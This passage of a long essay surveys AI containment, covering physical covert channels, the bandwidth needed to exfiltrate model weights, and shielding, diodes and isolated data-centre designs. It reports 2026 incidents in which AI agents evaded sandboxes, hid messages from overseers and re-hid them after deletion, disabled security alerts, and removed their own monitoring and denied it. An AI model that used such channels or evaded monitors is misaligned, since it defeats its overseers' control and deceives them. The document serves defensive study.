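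These signals came from screens and their cables. Bostrom's example was an AI that generates radio waves inside its processor. Carrara gives a range of only tenths of a metre for processors, with specialised receiving equipment. That figure reflects what people had tried by 2016 and isn't a physical limit. Still, it suggests that an AI in a computer without a screen would find it much harder to reach anyone by radio than the stories about screens imply.

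Carrara identifies the receiver as the main obstacle for radio. Few everyday devices can pick up these signals at a distance, apart from those with an AM or FM radio. Some eavesdropping experiments needed probes touching or almost touching the chip.

### Power draw

Signals can also travel along anything that conducts electricity. The NSA mentions power lines, telephone lines and water pipes, and says the signals can travel a mile or more. In 1951 the CIA reported that it had read plain text from the Bell device about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. The agency also found that the voltage on the power lines of some cipher machines varied with the number of rotors moving.

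By 1955 engineers had tried several ways to make the machines give off the same signal whatever they were enciphering. A teletype character consists of five on-or-off pulses, and each had produced its own spike. The engineers made all five relays operate at once so that a character produced a single spike, but its size still depended on the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Another design used ten balanced wires to make every signal look identical, but keeping them in balance proved impractical. The imaginary computer that always draws exactly ten kilowatts would have the same problem, with many more parts to keep in balance.

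A single computer draws little power, and the effects described so far consist only of information that an eavesdropper could collect. The power draw of the largest AI training clusters, however, physically disturbs other equipment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts as the processors in a training job work and pause together. In a trace the researchers recorded from a large job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

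The frequency matters because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small repeated pushes can build up into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues divide these into three ranges. Below about 1 cycle per second, regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other. Between 1 and 2.5, neighbouring generators can do the same. From about 7 to over 100, the heavy sections of a turbine can twist against each other, which could eventually break the shaft that joins them.

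An incident in January 2019 shows how far the effects of one source can spread. An unstable generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. The oscillation did no serious harm. Choukse and colleagues point out that the synchronised part of a large training job's power draw could be much larger.

They report that several utilities have documented effects from synchronised computing, but they present broken shafts as a risk and describe no actual case. By their figures, the shaft frequencies begin well above those of most of the variation in their trace, although the variation's frequencies can shift as training methods change. Smaller effects are easier to produce. Rapid swings can make lamps flicker, and NVIDIA acknowledges that other grid customers can experience the changes as voltage spikes or sags.

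*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes still larger AI training campuses, ranging from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, with some 2-gigawatt sites already partly in operation. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) treats the swings in power draw as a cause of large voltage deviations on local networks, and proposes a way for the network to compensate for them.

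Operators can also reduce the swings at the source with filler work. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that does this, and it could keep power draw at up to the processor's full rated level while slowing the training job by less than 5 per cent. To smooth a swing that repeats 20 times a second, the program has to act every 50 milliseconds, but the processors' reliable power readings arrive only every 100. Firefly therefore monitored a faster measure of the processors' activity, which took up many ordinary processor cores.

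*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw. This helps the grid but is not necessarily enough for containment.

To use these swings, an AI would need some control over the training schedule that causes them. The ability to schedule work across thousands of processors would be enough, but an AI with that ability would already control a very large machine.

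### Sound, light and heat

Components vibrate as current passes through them, and moving parts make noise. The NSA found that a microphone outside the room could seldom record machine sounds well enough to be useful, and that even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. Directional microphones worked from hundreds of feet away if nothing stood between them and the machine. A bugged telephone in the same room was a more realistic threat. Ordinary acoustic tiles made eavesdropping easier because they absorbed echoes that would have blurred the sound.

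Deliberate signalling by sound works better, as long as the computer has a loudspeaker. In tests with ordinary laptops, desktops and mobile devices, Carrara achieved hundreds of bits per second without people in the room noticing, and thousands when nobody was there. Such signals can reach tens of metres, though walls and doors usually obstruct them. Removing the loudspeaker makes a large difference, because although the processor still makes a faint noise, earlier researchers had picked that up only from tenths of a metre away.

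Light from a screen or an indicator lamp can carry hundreds of bits per second to a camera several metres away. The camera needs a clear line of sight, so a windowless wall blocks the signal. Infrared links reach megabits per second, but only because they use parts built for communication, which few computers have. Vibration through a desk can carry tens of bits per second from a device with a vibrating motor, such as a phone, to a motion sensor a short distance away.

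Heat is the effect that would help a boxed AI least, because it has a short range and is by far the slowest carrier Carrara covers. The processor must run at full load to get hot enough, and even then the channel carries only tens of bits per hour. The receiver must touch the sending computer or be within tens of centimetres of it. In one experiment heat carried a signal over several metres, but the signal went from the building's heating and cooling system to the computer.

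Noise affects how far the figures from these experiments can be trusted. Many of the measurements come from laboratories, and *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the capacity of a covert channel may be significantly different where a system actually operates. The catalogue's control PE-19 requires protection against electromagnetic leakage but sets no universal limit, and the choice of measures depends on how sensitive the system is.

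The experiments also used a weak test of whether a signal was hidden. Carrara notes that researchers had called a signal hidden if people couldn't perceive it, and had assumed that nobody was looking for it with instruments. An AI's guards presumably would be, so the AI would have to send more weakly or less often to stay hidden, which would lower the data rates.

### Programs that share a machine

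A second program running on the same processor doesn't need any of these physical carriers. It can observe the first program through timing channels, such as the delays in shared caches that seL4's developers tried to prevent, and nobody has to be near the computer. According to *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (Szefer, 2016), a spying or cooperating program only has to run on the same machine, and some attacks don't require even that, because an observer elsewhere can learn something from how long the victim's program takes. For an AI in a data centre that also serves other customers, a neighbouring program is a much more plausible receiver than a stranger with an antenna.

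In its control SC-31, NIST aims only to limit these channels, as Lampson suggested. It asks developers to look for covert channels within a system and estimate the maximum capacity of each. In a stricter version, it also asks them to reduce that capacity to a level set by the organisation that applies the control.

Programs that share memory chips can also change each other's data. A chip stores each bit as an electric charge, and the cells are so close together that heavy activity in one area can disturb the charge in the next and flip some bits. One program can therefore alter data that the operating system forbids it to touch. Researchers reported the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto produced it in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, and the flipped bits greatly reduced the accuracy of AI models stored there.

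Unlike a timing channel, disturbing memory doesn't require another program to measure delays, because the affected program goes on running with the wrong data. If the boundary of the box is a single program, disturbing memory outside it is an effector in a fairly ordinary sense. It is crude because which bits flip depends on small variations in the chip, and error-correcting memory repairs many of the flips. Even if the boundary is the whole computer, the disturbance could help an AI get out if it corrupted the program enforcing the containment.

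### How much a slow channel can carry

Whether rates this low are dangerous depends on what the AI needs to send. At 1,000 bits per second, a 1,000-byte message (about 170 English words) takes 8 seconds, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes about 250 years. For each carrier, the table uses one round figure of the same order of magnitude as the rates Carrara reports for deliberate signalling, and assumes no errors or interruptions.

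| Carrier | Rate | 1,000-byte message | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, from a loudspeaker | 1,000 bits per second | 8 seconds | 250 years |
| Radio from a screen, or visible light | 100 bits per second | 80 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Vibration | 10 bits per second | 13 minutes | 25,000 years |
| Heat | 10 bits per hour | 33 days | 90 million years |

So none of these channels is a realistic way to copy a large model. Compressing the model to half its size, or running ten channels at once, would still leave most of the times in the table at decades or more. But the same channels are fast enough for text. Carrara calculates that a person typing 80 words a minute produces about 48 bits per second, which sound, light or radio could carry as fast as the person typed. A 256-bit encryption key would take under half a minute at 10 bits per second and about a day over the heat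 channel, which might still be fast enough to be useful.

The conclusion about copying holds only if the channel is slow. An infrared link at a million bits per second could carry the whole model in about three months. Carrara also cites a calculation that the signal leaking from a flat screen could carry over 100 million bits per second, enough to send the model in less than a day. But that figure is a theoretical capacity, based on a signal measured with a magnetic probe right next to the screen, and no planted software had come near it. Builders who want to rule out copying would do better to remove infrared parts and keep strangers' equipment away from the screen than to guard against signals carried by warm air.

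A smaller model would be easier to send. One with a billion 8-bit parameters would take about three months at 1,000 bits per second, but it would be far less capable than the largest models. Something outside would also have to store the data and run the model.

A short message avoids the problem of size, but someone or something still has to act on it. Attackers who have crossed air gaps in practice arranged this more simply. Carrara describes Fanny, malware that became public in February 2015, which collected information from computers with no internet connection and delivered commands to them through hidden storage on removable drives that people carried between machines.

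## What AI developers observed in 2026

People designed the signals in all these experiments and wrote Fanny. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October 2026, reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools) passed messages to each other through a side effect of the hardware they shared. OpenAI had asked them to do this as part of a test. The post is mainly about how the company now keeps its models off the internet.

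### Training on a stored copy of the web

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier (most capable) models in an "offline world" with stored web pages, an internal search index and a message board. Agents still have browsers and coding tools, but they can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This setup limits a model's ability to affect the internet much more than its ability to learn from it.

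Two escapes led to the change. In the July evaluation that ended with the attack on Hugging Face, the models worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to a 28 July update from OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access but got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in this service.

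In the second escape, on 20 September, a research model had the harmless task of identifying the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool turned up nothing useful, and its attempts to reach ordinary search engines failed. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model then found a misconfigured network service and used it to put its questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training, resumed it on 1 October and decided not to continue training that model.

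OpenAI's offline policy was still in force on 18 November, when the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document describes containment in layers: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. However, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The company says it will keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

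### What the agents found when told to look

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack copies of its research infrastructure. According to the company's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found software flaws, escapes from virtual machines and hardware side channels between agents, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

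Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents did find vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services it had left connected to the outside, which gave them limited forms of internet access. The reassuring part of the result therefore depends on the monitors, which would have had to detect an attempt in time for someone to stop it. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today.

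The conditions favoured the attacking agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In some tests, OpenAI assumed the inner defences had already failed and gave an agent full control of its host machine to see whether it could still reach the internet.

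These conditions are sensible for a security test because a design that is safe only while nobody knows how it works may not stay safe for long. Murray and colleagues also assumed that an attacker knew all of seL4's code. But such a test measures what agents can do with a great deal of help, and provides little evidence of how likely they are to try.

In the hardware test, OpenAI placed agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer and asked them to exchange made-up secrets without a network connection or any shared file they could write to. The agents succeeded by using timing differences in the shared processor. OpenAI calls this a side channel, but since the agents used it deliberately, it was also a covert channel, of a kind Lampson described in 1973.

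The physics was not new either. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2017 paper in which human researchers sent data between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud through a similar channel, fast enough to carry a remote login session. The new development in 2026 was that AI agents could build such a channel themselves, including the code for their messages.

There is better evidence that agents can use a hardware side effect than that they can discover one. In most of the communication tests, OpenAI either pointed the agents to the channel or gave them rules for encoding and decoding messages. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit.

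Each agent also had a willing partner that could tell whether a message had arrived, which a boxed AI may lack.

Isolated agents can't discuss which protocol to use, but this may be less of an obstacle for two copies of the same model. Because they have the same training, they might independently choose the same protocol, much as two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the main clock. The reports of OpenAI's tests don't settle whether current models could do this, because the agents in the hardware test had agreed on a protocol before they began.

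The signal passed from one virtual machine to another but did not leave the computer. The campaign's three objectives were to reach the live internet, to cross an internal security boundary and to communicate between isolated agents. None of these required a signal to a radio or microphone outside, so the campaign is not evidence for or against an AI's ability to send one.

### Unplanned channels that nobody asked for

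OpenAI's October test does not show that agents use hardware side effects unprompted. In the July incident, agents did set up an unplanned channel without being told to, but that channel was in software.

The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work independently but left notes for one another in the internal package service to share methods of getting online. Their activity eventually caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff investigated, fixed the flaw they found and deleted the notes. When the tests resumed, the agents began communicating again by hiding messages in another part of the same service.

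In Lampson's terms, the agents were using storage that another program could read. They needed no unusual physics, and the service responded to them in ordinary ways, so they could see what worked. But they found a second path after people had closed the first, which undermines one reason for dismissing covert channels: that a model would never look for one unless somebody asked it to.

The agents might not have turned to the processor's timing if OpenAI had closed the second path too. Using it would have been slower and harder, and they might have given up or gone back to working alone. Nobody has reported an experiment that would settle this, such as one that gives isolated agents a reason to cooperate, removes every software path and does not mention hardware.

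### How the year's breaches got out

The other incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 also involved networks and software. In some, the models had no barrier to cross because the testers had given them internet access. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute did this deliberately when testing OpenAI's models, so that agents could find their own tools as a real attacker would.

Anthropic's report of 9 October also mostly concerns models that already had access to live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server and reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. In response, the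 company extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. According to the Tribune, Anthropic also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around the limits of their tools.

In other cases, including OpenAI's escape of 20 September, testers meant to keep the models offline but made a mistake in the setup. OpenAI reports another case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models, where a mistake in the test environment left the public internet accessible. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened during misconfigured evaluations.

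In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the models got online through a flaw in the software itself. Engadget also lists Google among the companies with misbehaving models, and The Indian Express mentions hacking incidents at Meta and Moonshot AI, but neither article describes the routes involved, so these cases can't be classified.

None of the incidents with a known route involved heat, sound, radio or a power cable. The closest thing to an exception is a remark by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*. Brown said in September that two isolated computers next to each other can communicate because they have temperature sensors. He was referring to studies, mostly academic, not to anything a model had done at OpenAI. Carrara had reviewed the same slow, short-range heat channel ten years earlier.

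The pattern of incidents helps show what to fix first. A developer whose models escape through misconfigured network services gains little by lining the room with metal. The pattern is much weaker evidence about physical channels. All these models had a faster and easier way out than a physical channel, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do in a computer with no network. If developers close the easy routes, the mix of incidents could change.

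### What disclosures can miss

Companies can disclose only the incidents they notice, and in several 2026 cases they noticed late. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on web pages. The police department says its systems marked the tip as spam and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, about ten weeks later. The tip went through an ordinary web form to an organisation that keeps records, so it should be far easier to trace than a change in a fan's speed.

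Staff can also see a warning and misjudge it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting unauthorized internet access. A month later, on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some of these early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

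During the September escape, the monitoring worked but the response was slow. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. The system should have stopped the run automatically but didn't, and the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In that time, a channel carrying only 10 bits per second could send about 11,000 bytes.

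Models can also damage the monitoring. In early October, during internal programming work, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

When OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had earlier misbehaved, its new monitoring system detected considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those it missed to be of low severity. Anthropic tested its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web use, and they stopped every case in its October report. Both companies were testing against behaviour they already knew about, so these results are a poor guide to how much unfamiliar misbehaviour they would miss.

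Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

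A physical signal would be harder still to notice, because it creates no network traffic to log. Monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions might catch it, since the model would have to run a program that made the hardware's activity vary. But they would have to identify the program's purpose, and a job that alternates between heavy and light work can look ordinary. After the red-team campaign, OpenAI added a check for models that cooperate in secret, which might help detect signals between agents on its own machines.

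Records kept by outsiders provide a partial check on what models have done. Models' actions reached Hugging Face's systems and the Philadelphia police department, and both had records of them. If a physical signal had led to a break-in or a payment, somebody would probably have noticed the damage, even without knowing how it began. The absence of any such report is therefore modest evidence that no physical escape has had serious consequences. It provides almost no evidence about signals that reached nobody, or about receivers that haven't yet acted.

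## Designs for a physically isolated AI and what they leave open

No measure that OpenAI or Anthropic announced in 2026 would stop a signal sent through a power cable. Governments have long built rooms that would at least weaken such a signal, to keep spies from reading their machines' emissions, and several recent proposals adapt these rooms to AI. How well they would contain an AI that was trying to escape depends partly on whom the designers were guarding against.

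### Outsiders and insiders

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars, who wants to steal or sabotage the models inside. It also lists misaligned AI, meaning a model with goals its developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect most of the same defences to help against misaligned AI, but the draft has no measures specific to it yet.

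Protecting a computer from eavesdroppers and containing an AI require much of the same shielding, since a wall that keeps radio waves from a spy's antenna also weakens a signal that an AI sends on purpose. But an AI that can run its own code might choose the frequency where the shielding is weakest, put its whole signal there and repeat it for months. Engineers would have to test the walls against the strongest signal that software can produce, because the accidental emissions of normal work could be much weaker.

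*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a literature survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about a data centre whose owner is not trusted. The owner has signed an agreement limiting the use of AI chips but might smuggle data past the inspectors' monitors, perhaps with transmitters hidden inside the servers. An AI would have to get somebody to install a transmitter for it. The fastest rates in the survey, such as 17 megabits per second of ultrasound through a steel plate, come from purpose-built hardware, so they are poor evidence of what software could do. If time were short, MIRI would first block radio from standard components and signals in power lines, because both are fast without any hidden hardware. The same order suits a box built to contain an untrusted AI.

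Some defences against model theft could make an AI harder to monitor. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that decrypt data only inside the chip and block access even from the computer that controls them. A thief who took over that computer couldn't read the model, but neither could monitoring software running on it. Overseers would have to put their monitors inside the protected area or at the point where output leaves it.

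### Air gaps, rate limits and data diodes

An air gap removes the outside network connection that nearly all the escapes of 2026 used, but it leaves the physical channels and anything people carry in and out. A network described as air-gapped can also be less isolated than the term suggests. Thiergart and colleagues call their network air-gapped because it has no connection to outside networks, but it may join data centres and offices in different cities by encrypted links. Encryption prevents eavesdropping on those links but doesn't stop an AI at one end from attacking the computers at the other.

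Inside this network, the builders place the models' parameters in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, and have hardware limit how fast data can leave. The limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. If they want the theft of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, to take ten years, they can let out about 25,000 bits per second. That is also enough for some 540 words of English per second, so the limit hardly restricts what the model can write to people.

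A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with nothing to carry light back. Ordinary network links return acknowledgements, and a program could hide a message in their timing. A diode that points inwards lets operators load data into the box without opening that path. With one that points outwards, the AI can send results but learns nothing through the link about their effects, like Touchette and Lloyd's blind controller. A diode doesn't inspect the data it lets through, and an AI that answers questions needs traffic both ways. Two diodes can provide it, but the AI can then learn about the effects of its answers from the questions people send after reading them.

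### Faraday cages, distance and noise

Radio emissions from a computer without a screen are a more serious problem than older measurements suggested. MIRI cites a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, in which software made ordinary memory chips transmit 300,000 bits per second at very close range, and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. The range was about 3 metres with a standard metal case and over 8 metres with a glass one. Carrara's review, four years earlier, had no comparable figure. At 100,000 bits per second, sending a trillion-parameter model would take about two and a half years.

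A Faraday cage works very well against signals of this kind. An alternating field weakens as it passes through metal, and engineers describe how quickly by the skin depth,

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ)),

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 9 decibels. MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at BitJabber's 800 megahertz at roughly 7 micrometres, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths, which would leave nothing measurable. In practice the signal gets out through doors, vents and cable openings. Some enclosures built to an American government specification achieve 100 decibels of weakening between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, but racks of AI processors need strong airflow and many cables, which makes that standard hard to meet.

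Low-frequency signals pass through the metal itself. At 60 hertz the skin depth of copper is over 8 millimetres, so a 1-millimetre sheet absorbs only about a fifth of the signal's power. MIRI reports an experiment called ODINI, in which software varied a processor's load to send 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage to a magnetic sensor 1.5 metres away. At that rate, copying the trillion-parameter model would take over 6,000 years, but sending a 1,000-byte message would take a little over three minutes.

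Distance helps most against magnetic fields, which the cage blocks least well. The field near a small source falls with the cube of the distance, and the signal's power with the sixth power, so moving the sensor from 1.5 metres to 15 metres would cut that power by a factor of a million. Radio waves fade much more slowly. In open space, weakening them by 100 decibels through distance alone would require moving the receiver from 1 metre to 100 kilometres away. The main benefit of distance against radio is that a wide guarded zone keeps strangers' receivers away. Distance also does little to weaken signals in a cable.

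Builders can also drown out what remains. MIRI proposes a jammer inside the enclosure that transmits unpredictable noise. If P is the strongest signal the sender can produce without being noticed, a the fraction that gets through the wall and J the power of the jamming, Shannon's formula gives

C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP/J).

Limiting a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires jamming about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal that gets through. The defenders can still listen for the AI's signals because they generate the noise themselves. Their sensors can subtract it or listen during short, unannounced gaps in the jamming.

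MIRI aims to limit covert traffic to a few thousand bits per second, because inspectors mainly want to prevent secret training runs and the copying of models. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model takes over three years, but sending a 1,000-byte message takes under two seconds, so builders worried about messages would need a much lower limit. In MIRI's scenario, the suspected owner also has to avoid ever being caught, because one proven violation defeats the owner's purpose. An AI that needs only one signal to get through might not care if somebody detects it afterwards.

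### Making power and cooling less informative

In an experiment MIRI cites, software sent about 1,000 bits per second along a power line by varying how hard the processor worked. Filters block high frequencies, but they have to let the 50- or 60-hertz supply through and cannot cut off sharply just above it without wasting a lot of power. Commercial filters built for secure facilities typically pass signals up to a few kilohertz or more. MIRI calculates that an unfiltered band of 10 kilohertz could carry 10,000 bits per second in each of the 64 cables in a group of eight racks, if signal and noise were equally strong. It estimates that adding noise that only the defenders can subtract would cut this to tens of bits per second per cable.

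Batteries and filler work even out the slower changes that filters let through. Builders could also run a small machine entirely on batteries, with the power cable disconnected while the AI is running. A computer that draws 10 kilowatts needs 80 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour session, about as much as a large electric car's battery holds. Recharging afterwards would reveal only how much energy the whole session used. If a meter could distinguish 1,000 different totals, that would be about 10 bits per session, and the operators could remove those by draining the battery to the same level before each recharge. Running on batteries alone is impractical for a training cluster that uses a hundred megawatts.

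Cooling water also conducts sound well and voltages fairly well. MIRI roughly estimates that an electrical signal in ordinary coolant could carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second, though this would require equipment to inject and detect the signal. The proposed remedy is to let the water fall through air into a transparent plastic tank, which breaks the path for sound. An electrical connection between the water in the tank and the enclosure drains away the voltage. The transparent tank also lets inspectors see whether anyone has run a cable through the pipe.

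The water still carries away the heat, so its temperature rises and falls with the computer's workload. A pump that runs at constant speed and a large mixing tank would smooth out these changes. Suppose water flows at 1 litre per second through a well-mixed tank of 10,000 litres. If a 10-kilowatt computer switches between full load and idle every 30 seconds, the temperature of the water entering the tank changes by 2.4 °C, but that of the water leaving it changes by only about 0.004 °C. A change that lasts for days passes through almost intact. To hide that as well, the builders need a heater that supplies the missing heat whenever the computer does less work.

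### Damping sound and removing parts

Metal sheets stop airborne ultrasound because most of it bounces off where air meets steel. MIRI puts the loss at about 88 decibels per panel, and a ventilation duct with right-angled bends also weakens the sound at each bend. Soft mounts under the racks and air gaps between them keep vibration out of the floor. The low hum of a fan passes through walls more easily than ultrasound, so it also helps to run the fans at a fixed speed.

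Removing a loudspeaker is simpler than muffling it. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected rooms and want wireless parts physically removed or disabled. Removing them is safer, because software might turn a disabled part back on. Their draft also forbids windows except where safety rules require them, which keeps light from screens and lamps from carrying signals outside. Removing microphones and cameras also leaves an AI with fewer ways to learn what its emissions do.

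Builders have to check that the removed parts are really gone, and nobody can take every server apart. If a fraction p of the racks contains a forbidden part and inspectors dismantle n racks chosen at random, they find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided that they never overlook a part they have in front of them. Ten dismantled racks give a 65 per cent chance when one rack in ten is affected, but less than 10 per cent when it is one in a hundred. The processors and memory have to stay in any case, and BitJabber used nothing else as its transmitter.

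### RAND's data centre for running trained models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) combines several of these measures in a facility built only for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, which RAND calls realms, and uses data diodes to enforce one-way traffic. Formally verified protocols control what passes between realms, so designers can prove properties of the rules, as Murray and colleagues did for seL4. RAND applies this approach from the overall concept down to the circuits and leaves out every feature that inference doesn't require, since a smaller system is easier to verify.

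The facility would need limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND maintains that builders could start today with proven technology. Its next steps are a detailed design and a prototype.

RAND designed the facility to protect models from states, but two of its constraints would also help contain the model inside. An AI that can't install or change software has less control over what the hardware does, and so over what the hardware emits. Strict partitioning would make it harder for the AI to reach a neighbouring program. The same constraints exclude much of what developers now want from AI, such as agents that write and run their own code. The design does not cover training, which is when OpenAI's September escape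 happened. The proofs, like the seL4 theorems, would not cover physical effects missing from their formal model.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed BoMAI, a theoretical agent that works in episodes. For each episode, an operator enters a sealed room with the agent's screen and gives the agent rewards. The episode ends when the operator asks to leave, and the door opens only after that. The agent is designed to maximize only its reward within the current episode. Anything it arranged in the outside world would come too late to increase that reward, so it has no incentive to try. This argument holds only if no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

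One of the designers later sketched a room that might meet this condition. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum. Around the vacuum is a concrete box with the computer set into its inner wall, then a second vacuum, another concrete box and a Faraday cage. The operator reads the screen through the glass and types by blocking laser beams with a hand. If air leaks into either vacuum, pressure sensors trigger a memory wipe and explosives that destroy the whole structure. Blocking one particular laser disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors. A cap on the computer's power draw limits how strong a signal it could send, and stronger random noise outside would mask any remaining sound or vibration.

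A critic pointed out that the room also needs power, cooling and fresh air, and that any of these could carry a signal if supplied from outside. The designer answered that the power supply would be inside the inner concrete wall, with ice on the floor for cooling and perhaps an oxygen tank. This is plausible for a small computer. Heat can cross a vacuum only as radiation, and a rough calculation for a concrete cube 3 metres on a side suggests that a 1-kilowatt machine would keep the cube about 4 °C warmer than its surroundings. With a 100-kilowatt rack of AI processors, the wall would have to reach nearly 200 °C to radiate heat as fast as the rack produced it, which would be far too hot for the operator inside. The radiated heat would also vary a little with the computation, because a cap on changes in power makes them smaller but doesn't remove them.

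The critic's main objection was that any proof of security rests on a theory of physics, which the AI might understand better than its builders. The designer had suggested that an unknown channel would be harmless because nobody would be listening, but withdrew this when the critic replied that an unknown effect might move matter directly. The designer still thought such an effect very unlikely from a computer or a person with a limited supply of energy, and accepted a high probability of security. That seems reasonable for known conditions inside ordinary electronics, but it gives up the certainty of a proof.

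Another objection was that a secure box and an agent with no incentive to leave it are redundant, since either would be enough alone. BoMAI is an intermediate case, because it seeks high rewards and the easiest way to get them may be to manipulate the operator in the room. The critic concluded that the walls don't have to be perfect as long as breaking them is harder than manipulating the operator. The design keeps a manipulated operator in the room until the episode ends. What happens after the operator leaves depends on whether the agent was indifferent to it all along, as claimed.

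### What isolation costs

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) predicted that cost would decide how strictly developers contained an AI. They divided containment into three levels. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient. Medium containment raises costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude, for example by using specialised hardware or erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence and might involve putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place or restricting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers. They thought competition would rule out heavy containment because anyone who used it would fall behind.

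Nine years later, OpenAI's account of its own defences describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, which are all on the list for light containment. Babcock and colleagues had found that every major product of this type they examined had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. OpenAI's stored copy of the web requires more resources and probably belongs in the medium category.

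An air gap around a whole data centre would add considerably more overhead. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that the overhead would be heavy. He objected that research teams would have to move to the data centres. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, adds that he doubted whether the security was worth it for a company acting alone. It also cites a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training uses many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

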